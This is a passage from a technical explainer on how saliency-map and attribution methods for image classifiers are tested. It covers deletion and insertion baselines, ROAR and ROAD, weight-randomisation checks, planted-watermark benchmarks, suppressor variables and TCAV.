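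The insertion rankings were much steadier on the ResNet, though less so on the transformer. To find out why, Picard and colleagues measured how far out-of-distribution each altered image was, using the distance between its features inside the network and those of the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from strongly out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones.

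The difference arises because the tests start from different images. Deletion starts with a real photograph, and the output is highest in the first few steps, whereas insertion starts with only the baseline, and a good map raises the output while most of the picture is still missing. Picard and colleagues argue that insertion favours whichever methods bring the image back to something familiar in the fewest steps. If so, results agree across baselines because every baseline rewards this ability, which is irrelevant to whether a map is correct.

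One proposed remedy, symmetric relevance gain, subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score. Blücher and colleagues found that it stabilised the rankings, but when Picard and colleagues tested it with ten baselines and twelve methods, the rankings still changed. They suspect that the earlier test included too few baselines that remove much information.

Ideally, a baseline removes information without making the image out-of-distribution, but none of the existing baselines did both well. Those that lowered the logits most also produced the most out-of-distribution images. Filling the deleted region with generated content keeps the image in-distribution but can restore the evidence that was removed. In one example, a generative model rebuilt almost the same picture from two very different maps, one of them apparently random, so both maps would get the same deletion score.

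Their own proposal is a baseline image made for each network. A program searches for an image that brings the activations just before the output layer as close to zero as possible:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\ \big\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\rVert^2.$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the network up to that layer and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ builds an image from its spatial frequencies. The search keeps the strength $r$ of each frequency at its dataset average and adjusts only the phases $\varphi$, which determine where the patterns line up. If the search succeeds, only the output layer's constants contribute to the logits. The resulting images differ greatly between networks, which supports the view that no single colour works as an empty input for every model.

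This baseline balanced the two aims better than the others did, partly by design, because the search minimises the activations that produce the logits, and low logits count as successful removal. In the deletion test, the network also receives mixtures of this image and the photograph, which the search did not cover. A better balance doesn't prove that the resulting ranking of methods is right.

### Removing pixels and training again

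Training on masked images is also a way to test a map. Hooker and colleagues introduced one such test, ROAR (remove and retrain), in 2019. As Sarpong and Commey describe it, the tester removes the highest-ranked share of pixels from the images, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. The tester also does this with randomly chosen pixels. If the map found the important pixels, removing them should reduce accuracy more than random removal does. A companion test keeps only the highest-ranked pixels and checks whether a new model can still learn from them.

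Sarpong and Commey regard ROAR as one of the more defensible tests because it controls for the change in distribution. But it takes a great deal of computation, since each method needs a full training run for every fraction of pixels removed.

The more serious objection, which also applies to training on masked inputs, is that retraining produces a different model. Suppose the original classifier recognised horses only by a copyright tag. Once the tags are removed, the retrained model could learn to recognise horses by their manes, and its accuracy would stay high. ROAR would then give a low score to a map that highlighted the tag, even though the map correctly showed what the original classifier relied on.

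The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a map follows a bird's outline closely, removing the bright pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the retrained network can learn to recognise the bird from the hole. Rong and colleagues addressed this problem in 2022 with ROAD (remove and debias), which fills each removed pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise to make the outline hard to detect. They argue that results with and without retraining become similar once the shape no longer reveals the class, so the tester can keep the original model. This avoids the computation needed for retraining and the objection that the retrained network is a different model. However, the fill is another baseline, and it is smooth and preserves some of the surrounding colour, so the choice of baseline matters again.

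### Randomising the weights

The randomisation test, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a sanity check, requires only that a trained network's map should change when the network loses what it learned. The tester replaces the weights of the output layer with random numbers and computes the map again, then randomises the layer below as well, and so on down to the first layer. At each stage, the tester measures how similar the new map is to the original. In a second version, the tester trains a network on shuffled labels, so that it can't learn anything real about the classes, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

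Guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two methods that modify the gradient on its way back through the network, failed the first version of the test. Their maps stayed much the same after the weights were randomized, so they could not have been explaining what the network had learned. Such maps can still look convincing because they follow the edges in the photograph, which don't depend on the weights.

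Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because a program that ignored the model and drew new random dots each time would pass perfectly. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the test necessary but not sufficient.

Binder and colleagues went further in 2023 and argued that the test should not be used to rank methods. They showed that uninformative, noisy maps can get excellent results, since two noisy maps rarely resemble each other. They also pointed out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the bird's head produced the largest activations in the lower layers, it will probably still influence the output strongly through the random weights above them. A good method should then still highlight the head to some extent, and a test that requires a completely different map would penalise it for doing so.

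### Five perturbation methods on four Atari games

*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber and colleagues, 2022) found that a perturbation method can fail the randomisation test, even though these methods run the model for every map. Huber and colleagues compared occlusion, RISE, LIME, SARFA and noise sensitivity, their name for the blurred-spot method of Greydanus and colleagues. The agents were deep Q-networks trained on Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and the researchers computed maps for 1,000 game states from each.

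Randomising the output layer, which turns the network's internal activations into a score for each action, changed the noise sensitivity maps little. Two repairs were tried. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference, but replacing the formula with one that measured only the chosen action's score made the maps depend far more on the output layer.

If blurring a spot changes the activations below the output layer by $\Delta h$, the action scores change by $W\Delta h$, where $W$ is the output layer's weights. The original method reports $\tfrac12\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2$. Almost any weights make this number large where $\Delta h$ is large, so the map keeps its shape when $W$ is randomized. The repaired version uses only $w_a^\top \Delta h$ for the chosen action $a$, which can be positive, negative or zero depending on the weights. Huber and colleagues similarly suggest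 that the original formula picks up a general disturbance of the outputs.

LIME seemed to fail on one of the three similarity measures, the one that compares the directions of edges in the two maps. This was probably because LIME cuts a given game state into the same superpixels whatever the weights are, so the borders stay in place even when the attributions change. LIME did well on the other two measures, so an apparent failure can also come from the choice of similarity measure.

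To test faithfulness, they used insertion and avoided deletion, which they considered too similar to the way perturbation methods make their maps. Each step restored 84 pixels, about 1.2% of the frame. They ran the test with a black starting frame and with a random one, and measured two outputs. The raw score $q(a)$ of the chosen action reflects the value of the whole situation. The advantage,

$$A(a) = q(a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} q(a'),$$

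subtracts the average over all actions $\mathcal{A}$, which leaves the agent's preference for this action over the others.

The scores also depended on how the researchers scaled the insertion curves to compare game states. The agents sometimes gave a completely black or random frame a higher value than the real one, and rescaling each curve to run from 0 to 1 then turned it upside down. Across 28 variants of occlusion on Pac-Man, the standard deviation of the scores was between 10 and 49 with this rescaling, but between 1.1 and 2.1 when the researchers only divided each curve by the output for the original frame.

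All five methods have settings, so the researchers tried 4,918 combinations and kept the best ones that took no more than about three seconds per map. No method then did well on all four versions of the test. The winners depended on the output and on whether the method's perturbation suited the starting frame:

| Starting frame | Best for the value of the situation | Best for the choice of action |
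|---|---|---|
| Black | Occlusion with black squares | SARFA with black circles |
| Random | Occlusion with grey squares | SARFA with blurred circles |

This pattern has exceptions. In Breakout, LIME did best in most comparisons. In Space Invaders, grey occlusion narrowly beat SARFA for the choice of action with a random starting frame. RISE came closest to working everywhere, but it was considerably worse than the best matched method.

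The two rows support the two-pixel example. When occlusion used grey squares and SARFA used blur, their scores with the black starting frame fell to about the level of random maps. Blur also did well only with the random frame, although it is meant to avoid dependence on a colour. With their original black perturbations, both methods did poorly from the random frame. When the starting frame was random, random maps beat every method in the main comparison for the choice of action in Frostbite and Space Invaders.

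The difference between the columns is more encouraging because it has a sensible explanation. In Pac-Man, the other methods often highlighted the score display, but none of the SARFA maps the researchers looked at did. The display helps an agent estimate how well the game is going, but the agent doesn't need it to decide where to move. The methods measure different things here, and the test results reflect that difference.

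The rankings may depend on how the methods were tuned. Huber and colleagues chose the settings with the same insertion test they used for the final comparison, and their time limit excluded some settings that scored well. For example, occlusion scored 6.76 on their combined scale with one-pixel squares and 2.33 with two-pixel squares, but the one-pixel version took too long, at almost 11 seconds per map. A different time limit could therefore change which methods rank highest.

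### Is faithfulness one property?

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between their explanations. Disagreement alone doesn't show that any of the maps is wrong, since occlusion and Shapley values measure different things by definition. The tests used to judge which map is more faithful also disagree. Sarpong and Commey report that Tomsett and colleagues found only weak correlations between popular faithfulness scores, and that one score often ranked a method highest while another ranked it lowest.

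The horse classifiers with two cues show how this can happen without any error in the tests. Suppose a map highlights only the copyright tag. Sufficiency measures how much of the score is lost when only the highlighted part remains, and comprehensiveness measures how much is lost when that part is removed. For the "either" model, the tag alone keeps the output at 1, so the map has perfect sufficiency. Removing the tag also leaves the output at 1, so the map has the worst possible comprehensiveness. The results are reversed for the "both" model.

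Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such criteria can also rank maps of one prediction in opposite orders. Besides sufficiency and comprehensiveness, they consider infidelity, which checks whether the attributions predict the actual changes in output:

$$\text{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big],$$

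where $I$ is a random perturbation. Their example has four features and a total score of 20, and each perturbation switches off one feature. Switching off the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three sets of attributions:

| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity | Score with only the top two | Score without the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
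| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 7 | 5 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 6 | 1 |

The first set is best on infidelity, where lower is better. The second is best on sufficiency because its top two features preserve the most score by themselves. The third is best on comprehensiveness because removing its top two features leaves the least score. The first set consists of the occlusion values and predicts every single change perfectly, but its top two features retain only 1 of the 20 points.

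The example shows that reversals can happen even in a model where adding a feature never lowers the score. Shanklin and colleagues built the example for the proof, so it doesn't show how often reversals occur with real images. The weak correlations that Tomsett and colleagues found suggest that reversals aren't rare.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithfulness" is one requirement, accuracy about the model, rather than a single name for several unrelated properties. They show that eight common criteria, including insertion, all compare the model's output on the original input with its output on altered ones. The criteria differ in which altered inputs they use, which response counts in the explanation's favour and how they combine the results. On their view, a saliency map doesn't specify which claim about the model has to be accurate. A bright region could mean that the model needs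 these pixels, that these pixels are enough, or that the output will change by a certain amount without them.

This account fits deletion, insertion and similar tests well. It excludes ROAR because ROAR changes the model. The randomisation test also changes the model, so the account unifies only the tests that leave the model fixed.

They suggest choosing the criterion by what the explanation is for. Their main example is the notice that American lenders must send to applicants they turn down. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But if the record of heavy credit use is a mistake, correcting it would lower the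 score by 4, and the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking the factors by their individual effects would solve this problem, but it would miss factors that can replace one another, as occlusion does in the "either" model. The purpose therefore narrows the choice of measure but doesn't always determine it. For someone who plans to crop out the copyright tags, comprehensiveness is the right choice because it measures the effect of removing them.

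## Do saliency maps pass tests in which the answer has been planted?

Testers can check a saliency map on a network they have trained to use a known feature, whereas deletion scores and the randomisation test examine a network without knowing which features it uses. The testers alter the training images so that a feature such as a watermark predicts the label, train a network on them, and confirm from its accuracy that it uses the watermark. A correct map should then highlight the watermark. The test also needs a control network that ignores the watermark, because otherwise a method that highlights anything conspicuous would pass.

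### Pasted objects

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them into scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. Their dataset, BAM, combines ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene in 100,000 images. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, so the pasted object is relevant only to the first network's task.

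The accuracies confirmed this. Without the pasted objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance for ten classes, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. The dog clearly matters more to the object network, so it should receive a higher attribution there, even though nobody knows exactly how much it matters to either network.

Among the saliency methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest contrast between the two networks. Guided backpropagation, which also fails the randomisation test, kept showing the dog's edges no matter how little the network relied on the dog. In another test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a scene left a network's logits almost unchanged. Once the dog was added, most methods still gave that area a much higher attribution in over 80% of images. Only Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did better. Yang and Kim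 tested six saliency methods and TCAV, but no perturbation method.

### Labels that only the artefact can predict

Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that a network relies on it, because the rest of the image may predict the label just as well. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues made the rest of the image uninformative by assigning labels at random to photographs of two similar bird species. They then altered only the images with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring the edges of the picture or darkening its centre.

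After this, the bird is unrelated to the label. A network that does not use the alteration has an expected accuracy of 50%, and its chance of reaching 95% on 200 test images is about $10^{-44}$. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 exceeded 95%, so these must have used the alteration.

Nearly all the attribution should therefore fall inside the altered area. Zhou and colleagues count the same area in unaltered images too, because the absence of a watermark is evidence for the negative label. No method consistently came close to 100%. The best was GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients. It put 69% of the attribution in areas that covered 40% of the image on average, where a random map would put 40%.

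LIME was the only perturbation method in this test, and GradientSHAP outperformed it. Perturbation methods also have difficulty with absent features. Greying out a watermark with LIME can show that the watermark affects the score, but LIME can't add one to an unmarked image to measure the effect of its absence. Faint marks are also a problem because LIME's segmentation may not separate them from their surroundings. Zhou and colleagues varied the visibility of each alteration and found that no method reliably detected the faint ones, which people are least likely to notice without help.

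### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, used a program to render images of 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The program removes a beak by rendering the bird again without one, so the beak doesn't have to be covered with a grey square.

The network also sees such birds in training. Hesse and colleagues removed a random number of parts from birds in half of the training images and counted every species that matched the remaining parts as a correct label. Adjusting the labels this way avoids rewarding guesses from the background.

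One of their scores measures how well a map finds the relevant parts. A map scores higher if it marks enough parts to identify the species and leaves out parts and background objects that don't affect the output. Another score compares the map's ranking of the five parts with how much the logit drops when each part is removed. A score of 0.5 means no correlation, and 1 means the same order.

| Network | Finding parts: LIME | Finding parts: RISE | Finding parts: Integrated Gradients | Ranking parts: RISE | Ranking parts: Integrated Gradients |
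|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Vision transformer | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.65 |

LIME found the parts about as well as Integrated Gradients did, but it has no ranking score because Hesse and colleagues used a version that only marks superpixels as important or unimportant. RISE missed more parts, possibly because its masks are coarse and the parts are small. RISE on the vision transformer ranked the parts better than any of the other 23 combinations of method and network. On ResNet-50, though, its ranking was barely related to the measured drops, so a good result on one network is weak evidence about another.

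The true ranking in this test depends on the choice to define a part's importance as the drop in the network's output when that part alone is removed. Occlusion also measures this drop, but removes parts much less cleanly. The 50 species use few of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so three parts are often enough to identify a bird, and the network may hardly need any single one. A map that credited all the redundant parts could therefore score lower. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking score assumes a simplified model in which each part acts separately.

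*AttributionLab* (2023) tests occlusion itself, along with seven other methods, by comparing their maps with masks of the pixels that a synthetic task was designed to depend on. LIME ranked first, extremal perturbations fourth and occlusion sixth. Integrated Gradients ranked first in both the insertion and deletion tests on the same task, but only seventh against the designed masks. These ranks come from a single setting, and a task based on colours may favour LIME, which divides images by colour.

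### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In *Feature salience* (February 2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues published a test with the kind of control that many earlier studies lacked. They collected 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the "shortcut" version, a translucent watermark covered the same place in 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the "balanced" version, it appeared in half of all pictures regardless of the animal. The "unmarked" version had no watermarks. For each version, they trained networks from five random starting points on each of five splits of the data.

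They measured performance as the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Network | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each class | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Unmarked | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

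The shortcut network dropped from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the animal, so it had relied on the watermark. The balanced network did equally well on all three test sets. A method that reveals what a network has learned should therefore give the watermark much more importance in the shortcut network than in the balanced one.

Clark and colleagues computed maps for every test picture with and without the watermark, using deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation. For each map, they divided the average absolute attribution inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it for every network they explained.

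Whether the picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variance in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network was the shortcut or the balanced one explained only 2% to 3%. With the unmarked network included, the training condition explained 8% to 31%, but this doesn't help detect a learned shortcut, because the ratio was highest for the unmarked network, which had never seen a watermark in training.

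The maps for the shortcut network and the balanced network are nearly identical, so someone who saw either one would conclude that the network relied on the watermark. That conclusion would be correct only for the shortcut network. Clark and colleagues therefore question the well-known map from a horse classifier, which highlighted a photographer's tag. The classifier may well have used the tag, but the map could have highlighted it even if the classifier had not.

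This is partly because of how the methods use pixel values. Integrated Gradients multiplies a pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so a bright watermark gets a large multiplier if the baseline is 0 and white is 1. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same images encoded so that dark pixels were 1 and bright pixels were 0. The networks classified about as well as before, but under GradientSHAP and one variant of relevance propagation, adding a watermark now lowered the relative importance of its area. Deconvolution and the other variant still highlighted the watermark, probably because of its edges.

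A companion experiment changed the lightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. For every method except deconvolution, the importance assigned to the lightness channel depended mainly on how bright the test picture was, and hardly on whether brightness had predicted the class in training.

The unfamiliar watermark affected even the unmarked network, whose performance fell from 0.90 to 0.85 when watermarks appeared mostly on dogs, so it is reasonable for its maps to give the watermark some importance. Ignoring the signs also means that positive and negative attributions within the watermark count as importance even if they cancel. But neither point explains why the maps barely distinguish the shortcut network from the balanced one, when their performance shows that they use the watermark very differently.

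All five methods rely on gradients or backward propagation, so the result doesn't directly cover occlusion, RISE or LIME. Those methods have been tested in *FunnyBirds*, in *AttributionLab*, and by Zhou and colleagues, but none of these tests compares a network that uses a watermark with one that has learned to ignore it. A direct test would be simple, because Clark and colleagues have every test picture with and without the watermark. One could replace the watermark with the original pixels and compare the drop in score across the three networks. Covering the area with a black square would be less informative, because it would also hide the photograph under the watermark.

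### Pixels that help without carrying information

The balanced network might still use the watermark to correct the pixels under it rather than to guess the class. A feature that carries no information about the class but helps a model interpret other features is called a suppressor variable. *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a set of image tests with known suppressors, gives the example of a background that shows the general lighting. The background doesn't reveal which object is in the picture, but a model can use it to correct the object's brightness.

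*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) reduces this to two features. Let $z$ be the signal that determines the class and $\eta$ an unrelated disturbance, such as the lighting. The model receives

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta,$$

and can recover the signal exactly by computing $f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z$. The second feature has no statistical association with the class, yet the model can't do without it.

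Suppose $z = 1$ and $\eta = 3$, so the features are 4 and 3 and the output is 1. With a baseline of 0, both occlusion and Shapley values give the features attributions of 4 and −3. In stronger light, with $\eta = 30$, the attributions become 31 and −30, although the output is still 1. The suppressor's attribution can therefore grow without limit, even though the suppressor carries no information about the class.

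*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) treats such attributions as errors because it requires an important feature to be statistically associated with the class. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns that a high attribution for a protected attribute, such as a person's sex, may look like evidence of discrimination even when the model uses the attribute only to remove unwanted variation from other features. It also warns that someone might try to change an outcome by manipulating a suppressor, which has no effect on that outcome in the real world.

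However, by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, an attribution of zero for $x_2$ would be wrong, because the model subtracts $x_2$ and its output changes whenever $x_2$ does. Clark and colleagues accept that importance assigned to suppressors could reflect what a model has learned, although they don't think it would help people find faults in the model.

One side is asking whether the model's output depends on the background, and the other whether the background predicts the class in the data. Perturbing the image can answer the first question but not the second, because occlusion doesn't use the labels or measure how features vary together. An engineer who plans to crop the background needs to know that the model uses it, but the same attribution would mislead a doctor who wants to find signs of a disease.

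For linear models, one can answer the doctor's question by replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the two-feature example, the output is $z$, which is unrelated to $x_2$, so the suppressor gets zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends this approach to individual predictions of non-linear models. Its method, PatternLocal, starts with a local linear model from LIME, KernelSHAP or gradients and transforms the weights to reduce the influence of suppressors. It produced fewer false positives than other methods on the *XAI-TRIS* images. The corrected map is less suitable for the engineer, who wants to know about every pixel the model uses.

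### Cues that nobody suspects

In the tests described so far, the tester knows where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't suspect a cue. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays and dog photographs, always in a single class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to images of other classes switched more than 85% of the predictions to that class. In their normal networks, adding the cue switched fewer than 10%.

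They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. When the tag was in the image, the maps of networks that relied on it usually highlighted it, but the maps of normal networks highlighted it too. For dog breeds, the plain gradient's maps had a similarity of 0.71 to a mask of the tag when the network relied on the tag, and 0.76 when it did not. Clark and colleagues later found the same false alarm with watermarks. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

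Someone who doesn't know about the tag may also look only at images without one, where the maps have no tag to highlight. For the bone-age X-rays, three of the four methods gave only weakly similar maps for the faulty and the normal network. That difference would be little help to an engineer, who normally has only one network and doesn't know what its map should look like.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. Participants who hadn't been told about possible false cues didn't clearly reject the faulty networks, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Among those who had been told, only the group shown TCAV explanations clearly rejected them, with a median rating of 2. TCAV produced fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, but it can test only concepts that someone has thought to name, and it also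 missed the blur. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues effectively.

### From planted features to natural ones

Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. Passing one is weaker evidence, because planted cues usually have a clear location and predict the label strongly. Natural cues may cover the whole picture, overlap with legitimate evidence or matter only in combination with something else. Hesse and colleagues found that more realistic backgrounds and textures hardly changed their results, but they still recommend testing on natural photographs as well.

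Tests with a more certain answer are also less realistic. Random labels make it nearly impossible for Zhou and colleagues' networks to succeed without using the alteration, but nobody deploys a network whose task is unrelated to the object in the picture. Clark and colleagues kept the real task of telling cats from dogs, so their shortcut network used the animals as well as the watermark. The right share of importance for the watermark is therefore unknown, and only the comparison between networks is informative.

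Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before anyone relies on it. A hospital worried about scanner tags could add tags to its own X-rays, train a network that has to use them, and check whether the method highlights them. The watermark study is a reason to also train a second network on tags that appear equally often in every class, and to trust the method only if it gives the tag clearly less importance in that network.

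## How does TCAV test whether a model uses a concept?

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures how a class score responds to changes in a network's internal activations, whereas perturbation maps measure how it responds to changes in the pixels. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* to answer questions such as whether stripes raise a network's score for "zebra". The user defines the concept with example pictures, so it doesn't have to be one of the network's classes, and the network needs no retraining. TCAV produces a single number for a whole class. It needs the network's activations and gradients, so it can't run on a model that returns only scores.

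### From example pictures to a direction

The user collects one set of pictures that show the concept, such as pictures of striped objects, and a second set that don't, usually random pictures from the training data. The concept set can be small. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures from a search engine for some concepts. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) report an average of about 50 pictures per concept in Broden, a widely used annotated collection.

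The user then picks a layer, and the program runs both sets through the network up to that layer. Each image $x$ produces an activation $a(x)$ there. In a convolutional network, the program joins the grids of all the channels into one list, which has 100,352 numbers for the last convolutional layer of a ResNet50. Each image becomes a point in a space with that many dimensions.

Next, the program trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of points apart. It looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

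$$w \cdot a(x) + b$$

is positive for pictures with the concept and negative for the others. The boundary lies where this sum is zero. Moving along the boundary leaves $w \cdot a(x)$ unchanged, so $w$ is perpendicular to it and points towards the side with the concept. Dividing by its length gives the concept activation vector (CAV), $v = w / \lVert w \rVert$. If a layer had only two numbers and the classifier's weights were (3, 4), their length would be 5 and the CAV would be (0.6, 0.8).

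To check what a CAV represented, Kim and colleagues sorted other pictures by how closely their activations aligned with it. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because of the suits and ties in the example photographs. The user chooses the label "CEO" for the example set, but the CAV picks up whatever distinguishes those pictures from the random ones.

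### Four zebras

The remaining layers turn the activation into class logits. Let $h_c(a)$ be the logit of class $c$ as a function of the activation, so that $f_c(x) = h_c(a(x))$. The sensitivity of the class to the concept, for one image, is the rate at which this logit changes as the activation moves along the CAV:

$$S_c(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_c(a(x) + \epsilon v) - h_c(a(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_c(a(x)) \cdot v.$$

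This is a directional derivative. A gradient saliency map uses the rate of change for each pixel separately, while TCAV uses the rate of change in one direction that combines many activation numbers. The program computes it for every available image $x$ in the class, $X_c$, and the TCAV score is the share of images for which it is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_c : S_c(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_c|}.$$

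With the CAV (0.6, 0.8) for "striped", four zebra images might give these results:

| Image | Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.3 − 0.16 = 0.14 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.2) | −0.6 + 0.16 = −0.44 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.8 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. This means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit for three of the four images. It doesn't mean that stripes supply three quarters of the evidence for "zebra", or that three quarters of the zebras have visible stripes. The size of the rise doesn't affect the score, so the second image counts as much as the fourth. Kim and colleagues mention that the sizes could be used too, but they chose the share of positive signs because it is easy to interpret.

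TCAV can miss a concept that the model uses because it only tests a tiny step. In photographs full of stripes, the zebra logit may already have levelled off, so a tiny step towards more stripes would barely change it. Gradient maps can miss pixels for the same reason.

### Encoded or used

If a classifier can use a layer's activations to separate striped pictures from others, the activations contain information about stripes, but the later layers may not use it. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) treats these as two questions. The accuracy of the concept classifier shows whether the network encodes the concept, and the sensitivities show whether the network's output depends on that concept.

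Suppose the gradient of the zebra logit is (0.8, −0.6) for every zebra image. The sensitivity to the CAV (0.6, 0.8) is then 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The concept classifier could label every picture correctly, and a small step towards "striped" would still not change the zebra logit. A network that recognises cars may encode their colour this way, since early layers respond to colour in every image, whether or not it helps to identify a car. The TCAV score counts only positive sensitivities, so such a concept scores 0, the same as a concept that lowers the logit for every image.

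The concept classifier's accuracy can show that a concept is encoded only if it is measured on pictures the classifier wasn't trained on. A linear classifier can nearly always separate 60 pictures from another 60 when each is represented by 100,352 numbers, even if the groups are arbitrary. Kim and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on held-out pictures. It was high throughout the network for simple concepts such as colours, while for objects and people it was higher in the later layers than in the earlier ones.

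### Random images as a control

A set of randomly chosen pictures also produces a CAV, which has its own TCAV score. A meaningless direction can easily score 0.75 on the four zebras, since about 22% of all directions in that two-dimensional space do, including (0.8, 0.6). A single score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what meaningless directions score.

Kim and colleagues dealt with this by repeating the whole calculation, typically 500 times, with the same concept pictures but a different batch of random pictures each time. They then ran a two-sided t-test on the scores and discarded the concept for that class and layer if the mean did not differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high TCAV score for zebras, but the test filtered it out.

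Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, compare the scores directly with those of meaningless CAVs. They train 30 CAVs for the concept, and train the meaningless ones to separate one random set from another. They then use Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, to check whether the mean scores differ, and accept the concept if the p-value is below 0.01.

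The mean score of the random CAVs is usually close to 0.5 because swapping the two random sets reverses the CAV. Every sensitivity then changes sign, so a score of 0.75 becomes 0.25. The average over both orders is 0.5, as long as no sensitivity is exactly zero. Nicolson and colleagues still compute the mean for each case instead of assuming it is 0.5.

Passing the test shows that the score differs reliably from chance, but not that the concept has a large effect. If 500 scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.0045, so the difference from 0.5 is highly significant even though it is tiny. The test also can't detect a fault in the concept pictures, because every run uses the same ones. If all the striped examples also show grass, the CAV may partly represent grass in all 500 runs. A concept can also pass even if its score varies a good deal between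 runs.

### Stripes, aprons and damaged retinas

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, both trained on ImageNet. Many of their tests used a relative CAV, which replaces the random pictures with pictures of competing concepts. A relative CAV for stripes comes from a classifier that separates striped textures from dotted and meshed ones. A high score then means that the model associates the class more with stripes than with those alternatives, so the result depends on which alternatives the user supplies.

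As expected, "red" mattered for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. Other results showed associations that nobody had labelled in the training data. "Female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a concept for one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball". For "dumbbell", "arms" scored higher than the other concepts tested, which agreed with an earlier observation that an image optimised to activate a dumbbell neuron contained an arm.

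These results show that TCAV can quantify a suspicion about how a model treats a whole class. They are weaker evidence that the scores are correct, because the researchers judged most of them by whether they matched expectations, which tests their plausibility. The apron result is more interesting in this respect because it isn't one a designer would have wanted.

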